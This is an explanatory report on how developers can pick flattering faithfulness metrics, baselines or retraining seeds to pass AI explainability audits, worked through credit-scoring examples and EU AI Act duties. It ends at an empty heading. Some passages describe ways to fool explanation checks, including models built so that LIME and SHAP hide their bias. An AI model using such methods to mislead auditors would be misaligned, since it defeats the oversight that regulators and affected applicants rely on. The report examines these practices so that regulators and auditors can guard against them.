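# Metric shopping in AI explainability audits: what the rules leave undefined and what regulators could define

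## What is metric shopping in an explainability audit?

Metric shopping in an explainability audit means choosing the formula used to score explanations, or its settings, because the result is favourable, and reporting only that result. An explainability audit checks whether the explanations that accompany an AI system's outputs meet a legal or supervisory requirement. An explanation states why a model gave a particular output, for example by listing the inputs that mattered most. Lenders, hospitals and public bodies increasingly rely on models too complicated for their own staff to follow, and rules in several sectors now call for explanations of what those models produce. But an explanation can misdescribe the model, so researchers have devised many formulas to score how well the two match, and these formulas can give conflicting scores.

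### One refused application

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, work through an example of a refused credit card application in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They simulated 50,000 customers with ten credit-related inputs each, trained a neural network to predict which of them would default, and set the cut-off for refusal at a 25% probability of default. One applicant had missed no payments, but had a shorter credit history than average and three credit inquiries in the past year (a lender makes an inquiry when someone applies for credit). The network's estimate of this applicant's probability of default was 29.4%, so the application would be refused.

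A US lender must then give the applicant its principal reasons in a document called an adverse action notice. The network outputs a single number without reasons. With an old-fashioned scorecard, which adds up points for each input, the lender could find the reasons by looking at the points. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the value of another, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the developer has built the model.

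The Wells Fargo procedure compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. Here the reference is invented, with every input at the 75th percentile and a default probability of 1.6%. The procedure starts from the reference, switches in the refused applicant's values one at a time, and records how far the model's output moves at each step. Because the order of switching can matter, it repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Each input, or group of related inputs, gets a share of the gap between the two applicants. Length of credit history accounted for 59.4% of the gap, recent inquiries for 36.2%, and debt and card utilisation for the rest. The notice would therefore cite a short credit history and too many inquiries.

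A list like this is called a feature attribution. It gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, uses the same averaging rule, which comes from game theory, but usually measures contributions against an average over many cases instead of one reference applicant. LIME, another common method, makes small changes to the case being explained and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation.

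Attributions from the Wells Fargo procedure always add up exactly to the gap they are meant to explain, but this does not prove that they are right. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that, for credit refusals, exact addition confirms that the procedure has accounted for the chosen comparison but leaves open whether that comparison was sensible.

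A counterfactual explanation instead names a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. The refused applicant missed the cut-off by about 0.22 in log-odds (a stretched version of probability), while recent inquiries contributed 1.17 on the same scale. Nair and colleagues found noticeable interactions only among the debt and utilisation measures, so an otherwise identical applicant with no recent inquiries would probably have got the card. A counterfactual could therefore truthfully mention only inquiries, even though the attribution ranks credit history first.

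Counterfactuals also let the lender choose which explanation to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a lender correctly tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man and everything else had stayed the same.

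### Faithfulness, and what it is easily confused with

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. A loan officer would find "short credit history" a plausible reason for almost any loan refusal, whether or not the model used that input.

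Even an explanation that helps people can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text model whose answers come with highlighted words. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers. If a judge deciding whether a defendant was likely to reoffend mistook such highlights for the model's reasoning, the judge would be worse off than with no explanation, or at least more confidently misled.

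The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is widening in finance, where some institutions now use language models to turn attributions into fluent paragraphs for call-centre and compliance staff. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that these paragraphs may be plausible without being faithful to the model they describe.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, which does not establish that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests entirely, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

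The same reports often also give the model's accuracy and the stability of its explanations, but neither shows that the explanations are faithful. Accuracy measures the model's predictions. Given one customer who defaulted and one who did not, the Wells Fargo network ranked the defaulter as riskier about 80% of the time. An explanation can faithfully show why a model was wrong about an applicant, which is what a developer looking for errors wants. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) defines stability as how consistent SHAP explanations stay across different runs of a model. Stability is worth having, but a procedure that blamed every refusal on credit history would be perfectly stable and mostly false. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) lists faithfulness and robustness, its term for stability, as separate families of metrics.

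### Who checks, and what a score adds to the file

Different kinds of auditors can conduct an explainability audit, and the terms for them are not settled. In the conventional scheme, described in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a company auditing its own product performs a first-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner performs a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body hired for the purpose performs a third-party audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead calls an auditor hired by the company "external" and reserves "third-party" for those the company does not hire, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit. A consultancy hired by the developer could therefore be a third party under the first scheme but not the second. For metric shopping, who pays the auditor matters more than the label, because whoever pays for an audit usually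 has a say in its scope.

In a large US bank, the first person to examine the refused applicant's explanation closely is likely to be a colleague of the people who built the model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other banking agencies in April 2026, describes "effective challenge" by objective experts with enough independence and standing to bring about changes. Internal audit then checks whether that process works, usually without repeating it. Outside parties may validate models that a bank buys, and the supervisor can examine the whole arrangement. In the EU, the provider of a credit-scoring system (the party that develops it or places it on the market) will assess its own conformity. The AI Act prescribes a procedure based on "internal control" for most of the high-risk uses it lists, according to the European Commission's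 *Article 43*. Those duties are not yet in force because lawmakers postponed them this year. The banks covered in Clancy's (2026) *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* were relieved by the delay.

Any auditor's file will contain a description of the model, its accuracy figures, the explanation method and some sample explanations. A faithfulness score is meant to add evidence that the explanations are true to the model. For example, the attribution for the refused applicant implies that giving them the reference applicant's credit history, and changing nothing else, should lower their probability of default from 29.4% to roughly 6%. An auditor can make that change, rerun the model and see how close the result is to the prediction. Repeating this test on thousands of applicants and averaging the results gives a single score for the file.

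That auditor has already made several decisions. The auditor took the baseline, the value that replaces an input when a test "removes" it, from the reference applicant, but could have used a median applicant or one just over the approval line. The test could remove one input at a time or the top three together. It could give a higher score for a large drop in the predicted risk, or for a drop that matches the one the attribution predicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call the full set of choices (which comparisons to make, how to assess each, and how to combine them) a faithfulness specification. They prove that each of three published metrics can disagree with another of the three about which of two explanations ranks higher, and conclude that choosing among the metrics is not a neutral measurement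 decision.

A supervisor can learn little from an entry reading "mean faithfulness 0.87" without the specification behind it, and even less if the developer tried six specifications and reported the best result.

### Metric shopping and two neighbouring practices

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) demonstrates metric shopping with three explanation methods and a model that reads handwritten digits. The test scored each method by covering the pixels it ranked as important and tracking the model's response, with lower scores being better. When the pixels were covered with random noise, a method called saliency came first with 20.23 and one called LRP came last with 25.19. When they were blurred instead, LRP came first with 19.31. Researchers commonly use both noise and blurring, so a developer whose product relied on LRP could report the blurring result,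 describe the test accurately, and cite published work that used the same setting.

The model and its explanations were the same in both tests. This distinguishes metric shopping from two practices that researchers often discuss alongside it.

Metric shopping differs from choosing a flattering explanation method, which changes the reason an applicant receives. Metric shopping may leave that reason unchanged but change the grade the auditor receives for it. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, showed how much the choice of method matters by running a range of counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed a single field, the applicant's other investments, while another changed all fourteen fields, including sex. A lender with something to hide can switch algorithms, adjust an algorithm's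 settings, or rerun one that has a random component until it produces a convenient explanation, which will still be technically correct.

The other is building a model so that its explanations mislead. SHAP and LIME work by feeding a model altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real applicant. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) used criminal justice and credit data to show that a model can discriminate against real people but not on these artificial inputs, so the explanations don't reveal the bias. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated the original criminal justice experiment and found combinations of the two methods that expose the bias better. Such a model is a deliberate deception that an investigator with access to it could discover. Metric shopping leaves no trace in the model, so any surviving evidence is in test results that the developer left out of the file.

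The practices can support each other. Hinns and colleagues construct a case with five valid counterfactuals for a woman whose application was refused. If the lender's stated rule is to change as few inputs as possible, the best of the five changes her income and gender. The lender would rather not show that one, so it can look over the candidates and then announce that its rule is to minimise overall distance from the original application. The best counterfactual then changes her income, job contract and age. The margin is tiny, 1.025 against 1.044, but the rule is a standard one and the choice now looks principled. An auditor who checks the explanation against the announced rule will find that it complies. The rule in this example measures closeness, but the same manoeuvre would work with a faithfulness metric.

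Seth and Sankarapu note that manipulation of these metrics can be unintentional. A team might run several tests, get odd results from most of them, conclude that those tests suit its data badly, and keep the one that seemed to work. The conclusion may be right, but Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that there is no known correct explanation to check against, so the team cannot tell whether a test is broken or has found a real fault. They add that researchers usually choose settings by their own judgement, often following earlier studies, which leaves a wide range of respectable options. Suppose an unfaithful explanation has a one-in-five chance of passing any given test, and the tests are independent. A team that tries five will see at least one pass about two times in three. Real tests overlap, which lowers that figure, but keeping only a passing result always biases the assessment in the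 explanation's favour.

Metric shopping closely resembles selective reporting in science, where a researcher measures several outcomes and publishes only the one that came out well. Even if the published number is correct, it misleads readers, because its meaning depends on how many other results the researcher left out.

A remedy would have to apply before the results are known. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, saw that explainability metrics could be used under the then-proposed AI Act first to define the measures in a technical standard and later to verify that a system meets it. If the standard doesn't specify the metric, the developer can choose one during verification, after seeing the scores. Can developers do this under the present rules, and what could regulators define in advance to prevent it?

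## How are faithfulness scores calculated, and why do they contradict each other?

To calculate almost any faithfulness score, a tester changes some inputs, reruns the model and compares the result with what the explanation implies, as in the test on the refused applicant. Researchers have designed many versions of this test. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic metrics for explanations, covering faithfulness and other qualities, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Researchers have not agreed on which metrics to use.

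A model with three inputs is enough to show how the main metrics work and why they disagree. The inputs are an applicant's salary (A), monthly bank deposits (B) and length of credit history (C). The model's score is its confidence that the applicant will repay.

| Inputs present | A, B, C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A | B | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

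### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The simplest kind of explanation names one or more inputs and gives no numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two metrics for explanations of this kind. They worked with models that read text, where the explanation is a highlighted snippet. Let x be the case, s(x) the model's score for the output it gave, and R the set of inputs that the explanation names. Then:

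sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is the confidence the model loses when the tester removes everything except R. A low value supports the claim that R is enough to produce the output. Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses when the tester removes only R. A high value supports the claim that the output depends on R.

One explanation of the 0.90 score might name only A, and another only C. With A alone the model scores 0.60, a loss of 0.30, and with C alone it scores 0.40, a loss of 0.50, so the explanation naming A scores better on sufficiency. Removing A lowers the model's score by 0.05, to 0.85, while removing C lowers it by 0.25, to 0.65, so the explanation naming C scores better on comprehensiveness.

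Both results are correct. Salary (A) and bank deposits (B) carry much the same information, so adding B to A raises the score only from 0.60 to 0.65, and B makes up for most of the loss when A is missing. No other input makes up for the loss of credit history (C). "The most important input" could therefore mean the one that is most useful on its own, which is salary, or the one that does the most damage when removed, which is credit history. The averaging rule behind SHAP gives A and C equal shares of the output (0.288 each, with 0.223 for B), so it doesn't settle which is more important.

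The scores also depend on the length of the explanation. An explanation that names all three inputs gets the best possible result on both metrics, so the scores are only useful for comparing explanations of equal length. If the explanation may name two inputs, the best pair on comprehensiveness is A and B, because removing both leaves only 0.40. That pair excludes C, even though C is the best single input on that metric. DeYoung and colleagues average their scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, but someone still has to choose the lengths.

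DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and published results on several measures without favouring any of them. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that definitions of faithfulness for feature attributions commonly differ in whether the tester removes the named inputs or all the others, and in whether the tester takes inputs one at a time or as a set. The reversal between A and C comes entirely from the first difference.

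### Deletion and insertion curves

Many explanations rank all the inputs instead of naming a few. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced a pair of tests for rankings of the pixels in an image. In the deletion test, the tester removes the top-ranked input, then the top two, and so on until nothing is left, recording the score each time. In the insertion test, the tester starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the inputs in the same order. Plotting the scores gives a curve, and the result is the area under it. With d inputs, this amounts to a sum (some versions divide it by the number of steps):

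deletion = s(x without the top 1) + s(x without the top 2) + … + s(x without the top d)

insertion = s(x with only the top 1) + s(x with only the top 2) + … + s(x with only the top d)

A low deletion total is evidence that the ranking starts with the inputs whose removal lowers the output most, while a high insertion total is evidence that it starts with those that restore the output fastest.

Deletion and insertion disagree about which of the rankings A, C, B and C, A, B is better. On deletion, where a lower total is better, starting with A gives 0.85 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 1.45 and starting with C gives 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 1.25, so the ranking that starts with C wins. On insertion, where a higher total is better, the totals are 0.60 + 0.88 + 0.90 = 2.38 and 0.40 + 0.88 + 0.90 = 2.18, so the ranking that starts with A wins. The two rankings differ only at the first step, where deletion amounts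 to comprehensiveness and insertion to sufficiency, so deletion and insertion disagree just as those two metrics did earlier.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) observed in *Making Sense of Dependence* that image explanations concentrated on a small area tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out explanations do well on insertion because they bring in useful secondary detail early. Their own method came first on deletion, and the RISE method did very well on insertion. They recommended deletion as the better test, arguing that it examines the model near the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. That is a serious argument, and it also happens to favour the test on which their method came first. A reader who sees only the recommended test cannot tell how much the argument and the result each influenced their recommendation.

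### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

When the explanation is a feature attribution, a stricter test can check the numbers themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as the error an attribution makes in predicting changes in the output:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions, one per input, and I is the list of amounts the tester subtracts from each input. The product φ·I is the sum of each attribution times the change to its input, which is the change in output that the attributions predict. The term s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual change in output. E is the average over many changes drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. Low infidelity supports the claim that the attributions predict how much the output will change.

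The choice of distribution can determine which attribution scores better. In the three-input model, treat "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0, and compare two attributions. The first lists what the model loses when each input is removed on its own: 0.05 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.25 for C. The second gives the SHAP-style shares, which are 0.288, 0.223 and 0.288. If the tester removes inputs one at a time, the single losses have an infidelity of zero and the SHAP-style shares have 0.033. If the tester removes all three together, the output falls by 0.80. The SHAP-style shares add up to 0.80, so their infidelity is zero, while the single losses add up to only 0.32 and have an infidelity of 0.23. An attribution that gave the whole 0.80 to bank deposits would also have an infidelity of zero in this second test.

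Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the tester makes tiny changes to single inputs, infidelity is lowest for the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each input. If the tester sets single inputs to zero, it is lowest for occlusion, which records how much the output drops when each input is removed alone. If the tester removes random groups of inputs with a particular weighting, it is lowest for the averaging rule behind SHAP. They presented this as a strength because one formula could unify many methods. But an auditor can learn little from "lowest infidelity" until the developer states the distribution of changes.

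Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, used correlation instead of squared error:

faithfulness correlation = corr(sum of φᵢ over the inputs i in S, s(x) − s(x with S at baseline))

The tester sets a fixed-size group of inputs, S, to a baseline value and leaves the rest unchanged. After repeating this for many groups, the tester correlates each group's summed attributions with the resulting change in output. A correlation near +1 supports the claim that larger attributions go with larger changes. This claim is weaker than the one behind infidelity, because multiplying every attribution by ten would not change the correlation.

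Group size is an adjustable setting, and changing it reverses the result in the three-input model. The table compares the list of single losses with an attribution of 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C.

| Attribution to A, B, C | Correlation, removing one input at a time | Correlation, removing two at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.02, 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.80 | 1.00 |

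Each attribution gets a perfect score at one group size and close to the worst possible score at the other. A correlation over three points can change a lot with small changes in the data, so a real model with dozens of inputs would rarely show such a large gap, but the same cause applies. Removing two of the three inputs leaves one on its own, which favors inputs that do well alone, while removing one input at a time favors those the model cannot replace.

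An online catalogue from DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, puts infidelity and faithfulness correlation in the same family of metrics. According to the catalogue, metrics in this family differ in how they disturb the inputs, how they compare the attribution with the model's response, and which statistic they use to measure the mismatch. Two developers could therefore report scores from the same family after testing different things.

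### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues put all of these metrics into a common form, built from the three choices in a faithfulness specification:

Faith(e) = Agg[ℓ(ω)], with each ω drawn from ν

The explanation is e. The comparison rule ν specifies which altered cases ω to compare with the original case and how often. The assessment rule ℓ gives each comparison a mark, using only the model's scores on the original and altered cases and, where relevant, the attribution. The aggregation rule Agg combines the marks into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form and checked that each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations as the original metric does. For the metrics described above, the three choices are as follows.

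| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The case with only the named inputs | Fall in score (small is good) | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | The case without the named inputs | Fall in score (large is good) | None needed |
| Deletion | The case without the top 1, 2, 3 … inputs | Score that remains (low is good) | Sum or mean |
| Insertion | The case with only the top 1, 2, 3 … inputs | Score recovered (high is good) | Sum or mean |
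| Infidelity | The case after changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The case with groups of a fixed size at baseline | Summed attributions paired with the actual change | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues also define contradiction between metrics. Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders of faithfulness. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness meet this definition in the three-input model, with "A" and "C" as the pair. Shanklin and colleagues' own proof covers infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It uses one four-input model and three attributions, each of which comes first on a different metric. Adding an input never lowers this model's score, so the reversals do not depend on anything odd about the model.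 The definition requires only that a reversal can occur. Evidence later in this report bears on how often reversals occur on real models.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that careful researchers have produced contradictory metrics because faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but only a definite claim can be checked, and explanations usually leave theirs ambiguous. A notice that gives "short credit history" as the reason for a refusal might mean that a longer history would have changed the decision, or that the short history was enough for a refusal regardless of the rest of the application. Comprehensiveness comes closer to testing the first claim, and sufficiency the second. Neither the wording of the notice nor the word "faithful" specifies which claim is meant.

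In the three-input model, "A" and "C" change places even though all eight scores are known exactly and nothing is sampled or estimated. This counts against the rival view that the disagreement is measurement noise, and that better metrics would converge on a single quantity called faithfulness. Sampling does add noise in larger models. A model with 30 inputs has 142,506 groups of five, so testers sample them, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that their sampled figure may not be accurate. More sampling would reduce that error but leave the metrics as far apart as before.

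Another account holds that people disagree about the concept of faithfulness itself, as they do about fairness, in which case technical detail would not settle the matter. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics share a standard of accuracy, because each checks a claim against the model's outputs on altered inputs. This reply is weaker than their answer to the noise account, because some of the agreement comes from how they chose the metrics. Their framework admits only metrics that judge a fixed model by its outputs, which excludes, for example, tests that retrain the model after removing inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must trace the model's internal computation step by step would reject all eight metrics, and that would be a dispute about the concept. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and lists of named inputs for predictive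 models. Within those limits, their account fits the evidence better than either rival.

Averaging several metrics would get an auditor closer to the truth if their disagreement were noise, but if the requirement is incomplete, the result depends on how the auditor weights sufficiency against comprehensiveness. Someone then has to decide which claim the explanation should support in a given setting, and give reasons.

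### What replaces a removed input

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a tester who removes one has to put a substitute value, called a baseline, in its place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines: zero, the average of the data, values drawn from the training data, and substitutes suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. As the test on handwritten digits showed, changing the baseline can change which explanation scores best, even when the metric stays the same.

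Even for a linear model that anyone can read, the deletion metric can favor different explanations depending on the baseline values that replace the removed inputs. Suppose a lender's model gives three risk points for each recent credit inquiry and one point for each open credit card. An applicant with two inquiries and five cards gets 11 points. With a baseline of zero, removing the inquiries takes off six points and removing the cards takes off five, so the explanation that ranks inquiries first scores better. If the baseline is instead a typical customer with one inquiry and one card, replacing the inquiries takes off three points and replacing the cards takes off four, so the explanation that ranks cards first scores better. In any linear model, the effect of replacing an input is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value, so changing the baseline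 can change which input ranks first.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studied the same effect for the standard baselines in image research. With a zero baseline, the best ranking of a linear model's inputs depends on each input's weight multiplied by its value. If the tester adds random noise instead, the best ranking depends only on the weights. A method that produces the best possible ranking under one baseline will therefore usually fall short under the other. Because this happens even with a model that is just a weighted sum, a better understanding of neural networks will not prevent it.

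Attribution methods also have their own baselines, such as the reference applicant in the Wells Fargo procedure. In the example with inquiries and cards, an attribution calculated against the typical customer gives three points to inquiries and four to cards. It gets a perfect result if the tester also uses the typical customer as the baseline, but its ranking of the inputs is wrong if the tester uses zero. A developer who tests an explanation with the baseline that produced it is partly checking the arithmetic. Testing with a different baseline may mark down an attribution that is accurate for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and the tests aren't either.

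Replacing inputs also creates cases unlike any in the model's training data. For example, a tester might set the length of an applicant's credit history to zero but leave a 20-year-old mortgage on the file, a combination no real applicant could have. The model will still produce a score, but if that score is lower, the tester cannot tell whether the drop came from losing the information or from the strange input.

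How much this matters depends on the metric. Picard and colleagues found that, on average, about 80% of an insertion score built up while the images were still far from anything in the training data, because insertion begins with an image that is all baseline. Deletion builds up most of its score in the early steps, while the images are still close to the original. On one of their two image models, insertion ranked the methods more consistently across baselines than deletion did. They think this is because insertion rewards whichever method soonest produces images that resemble the training data, whatever the baseline, so the consistency may not be the sign of quality that an auditor might take it for.

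More natural replacements can leave the information in place. Among the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tried, those that removed more information tended to produce stranger images, and none both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Software that fills the gap with a believable background may not remove the information at all. In their example, a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the tester cuts out the snow, the software paints it back in to match the rest of the scene, so the evidence the model relied on stays in the picture. Their solution, generating an image that gives the model's last layer no signal, improved the trade-off. But it gives every model a different baseline, so scores for two competing products would no longer rest on the same comparison.

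For data in tables, Sarpong and Commey set out two formal ways to remove an input. The interventional way overwrites it with reference values and ignores how it relates to the other inputs, which is how the 20-year-old mortgage ends up beside a credit history of zero. The conditional way averages the model's output over the values the input could plausibly take, given the other inputs. The two agree in general only when the inputs are independent, which they seldom are in credit and medicine. The conditional way avoids impossible applicants, but it requires estimating how all the inputs vary together, which is hard. It can also assign importance to an input the model never uses. If a model uses salary but not postcode, and postcode predicts salary, then knowing the postcode changes the expected salary and so the expected output. An auditor has reason to choose the interventional way to learn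 what the model computes, and the conditional way to learn what information the decision reflects, including information that reaches it through other inputs. An explanation could therefore score well under one and badly under the other, with both scores correct.

### The attribution impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The theorem is correct, and a computer has checked the proof in the Lean language. But it concerns a different conflict from the one between metrics, and it uses "faithful" in a narrower sense.

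The theorem uses numbers that measure each input's overall importance to a model, such as average SHAP values. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the first has a higher importance number for that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, for example when a developer retrains on the same data with a different random seed. It is complete if it places one input above the other in every pair.

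The proof needs one assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two inputs in a correlated group, the training procedure must be able to produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking of salary and bank deposits has to put one of them first, say salary. If the ranking is stable, it must put salary first for every model, including one that relies more on deposits. But a faithful ranking for that model would put deposits first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts deposits first.

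Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds whenever the inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure is random and treats them alike. They describe one step in that argument as informal, the claim that a trained model will almost never give the two inputs exactly equal importance. Correlation alone does not guarantee the assumption, and real inputs are seldom perfectly interchangeable. If salary predicts repayment much better than deposits do, every retrained model may rank salary first, and a single ranking could then be faithful, stable and complete. Even so, Caraker and colleagues found that rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They list three ways to avoid the problem: uncorrelated inputs, a training procedure that always produces the same model, and a procedure with a built-in preference among the inputs.

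So the theorem rules out a single ranking, without ties, that stays faithful to every retrained version of a model. A ranking can still be faithful and complete for the one model a lender uses, but it may change when the model is retrained. The theorem also allows rankings with ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance numbers over at least 25 separately trained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1% and shows interchangeable inputs as tied. But the averaged ranking describes what models of that kind tend to learn, and an applicant refused by one model may reasonably want to know about that model.

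The theorem also takes the importance numbers as given. A ranking that matches badly calculated SHAP values would still count as faithful under its definition, so the theorem cannot help decide whether an attribution is true to the model. It also does not explain why metrics contradict each other, since sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree in the three-input example even with one fixed model and no retraining. A developer could not fairly cite the theorem to excuse a poor result on one metric.

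The theorem does matter for audits that also check stability. If an auditor asks for a full ranking of correlated inputs that is faithful to the model in use and stays the same after retraining, the request may be impossible to meet honestly. The theorem also points to another way to get a convenient result. If retraining with different seeds changes whether salary ranks above bank deposits, a developer can retrain until the preferred ranking appears, then truthfully report that it is faithful to the final model.

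## What does EU law require, and who decides whether an explanation is good enough?

The EU's AI Act requires explanations, or the means to produce them, at four points in the life of a high-risk system. It sets no test at any of these points for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Providers also judge their own compliance for credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list. A separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. A 2025 ruling on the GDPR by the EU's Court of Justice comes closer than the AI Act to defining a faithful explanation.

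The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, hiring and policing. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product those laws cover, such as a medical device. The duties that concern explanations are these:

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
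| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | National authorities and, for some systems, approved outside assessors | A technical file showing that the system complies |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use |
| Article 14 | Provider | Deployer, for the staff who oversee the system | A system that those staff can understand, correct and stop |
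| Article 86 | Deployer | A person adversely affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Four duties and no named test

The provider must write the technical file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the file must describe the system's general logic, what it optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. It must also include an assessment of the technical measures deployers will need to interpret the outputs.

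Annex IV also requires the provider to record the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, and to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. The provider must include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. A provider that relied on a faithfulness score to show that deployers can interpret its system would therefore have to name the metric. But the provider chooses the metric, and the annex doesn't require it to test faithfulness at all.

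Whether the file would reveal metric shopping depends on how a supervisor reads "all test reports". If a provider tried six faithfulness specifications on a credit model and kept the best result, a strict supervisor could insist that the file include the other five runs. The provider could reply that those runs were exploratory, that nobody wrote them up, and that the annex covers only the procedures the provider used to validate the system. The strict reading fits the purpose of the file better, but the wording allows both.

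Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The transparency required depends on what the provider and deployer need to meet their other duties, so the article states a purpose but does not set a specific level. The instructions for use must be correct and clear, and must describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". A provider whose system comes with SHAP attributions must tell the deployer about them but does not have to report how well they match the model.

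Providers must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions, but they don't have to declare a metric for explanations. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring performance. A provider can still shop for a flattering accuracy metric, but the deployer at least learns which one it chose.

Article 14 covers human oversight of the system while it is in use. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can "correctly interpret" its output with the interpretation tools available, override that output, and notice their own tendency to over-rely on it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the right competence and authority. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would prevent correct interpretation, yet Article 14 contains no test that the provider or the overseers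 could use to detect that the interpretation tool was misleading.

Article 86 places the duty on the deployer rather than the provider. If a bank relies on an Annex III system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation. It must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that bought its scoring system will usually have to produce the explanation with the provider's tools, so a weakness in the provider's faithfulness test can affect the explanation the applicant receives, even though no one at the bank chose it.

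"Main elements" is as ambiguous as "most important input". In the three-input model described earlier, a bank could name either salary or credit history as the main element of its decision and cite a published metric to support either choice.

There is a good argument that all four duties imply faithfulness, although none mentions it. Instructions cannot be "correct" if they misdescribe the model, and nobody can "correctly interpret" an output using a false account of it. Under a recital to the Act, which is not binding but guides interpretation, an Article 86 explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant given the wrong reason will contest the wrong thing. A court would probably find that an invented explanation breached the Act. But the argument does not settle whether an explanation complies if it passes one respectable test and fails another, which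 is when the choice of metric matters.

### The provider grades its own work

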